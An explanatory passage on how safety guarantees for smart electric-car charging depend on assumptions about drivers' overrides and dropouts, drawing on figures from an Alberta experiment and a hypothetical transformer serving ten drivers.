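Some guarantees have to include an assumption about people because the system gives them a choice. In the Alberta experiment, drivers could override the software and charge immediately if they gave up that day's reward, and they did so in only 44 of 5,743 cases. Suppose a transformer serves ten drivers and can safely carry three cars that ignore the schedule. An engineer could then prove that it won't overload as long as no more than three drivers override the software at once. If drivers decided independently and at the observed rate, four or more would override it less than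 once in a million evenings, but a storm warning could make all ten do so on the same evening.

The engineer could remove the override button, but the software might still be unable to charge every car before its owner wanted to leave without overloading the transformer. In the experiment, it allowed the overload in such cases. A stricter version would leave some drivers with too little charge, and they might quit the program. Even with the button, 20 of the 70 cars with scheduled charging left the program, compared with 9 of the 70 on the off-peak price. Nine of the 20 left because of password problems with Tesla accounts. Drivers who quit can charge at any time, so the guarantee also needs a limit on how many quit.
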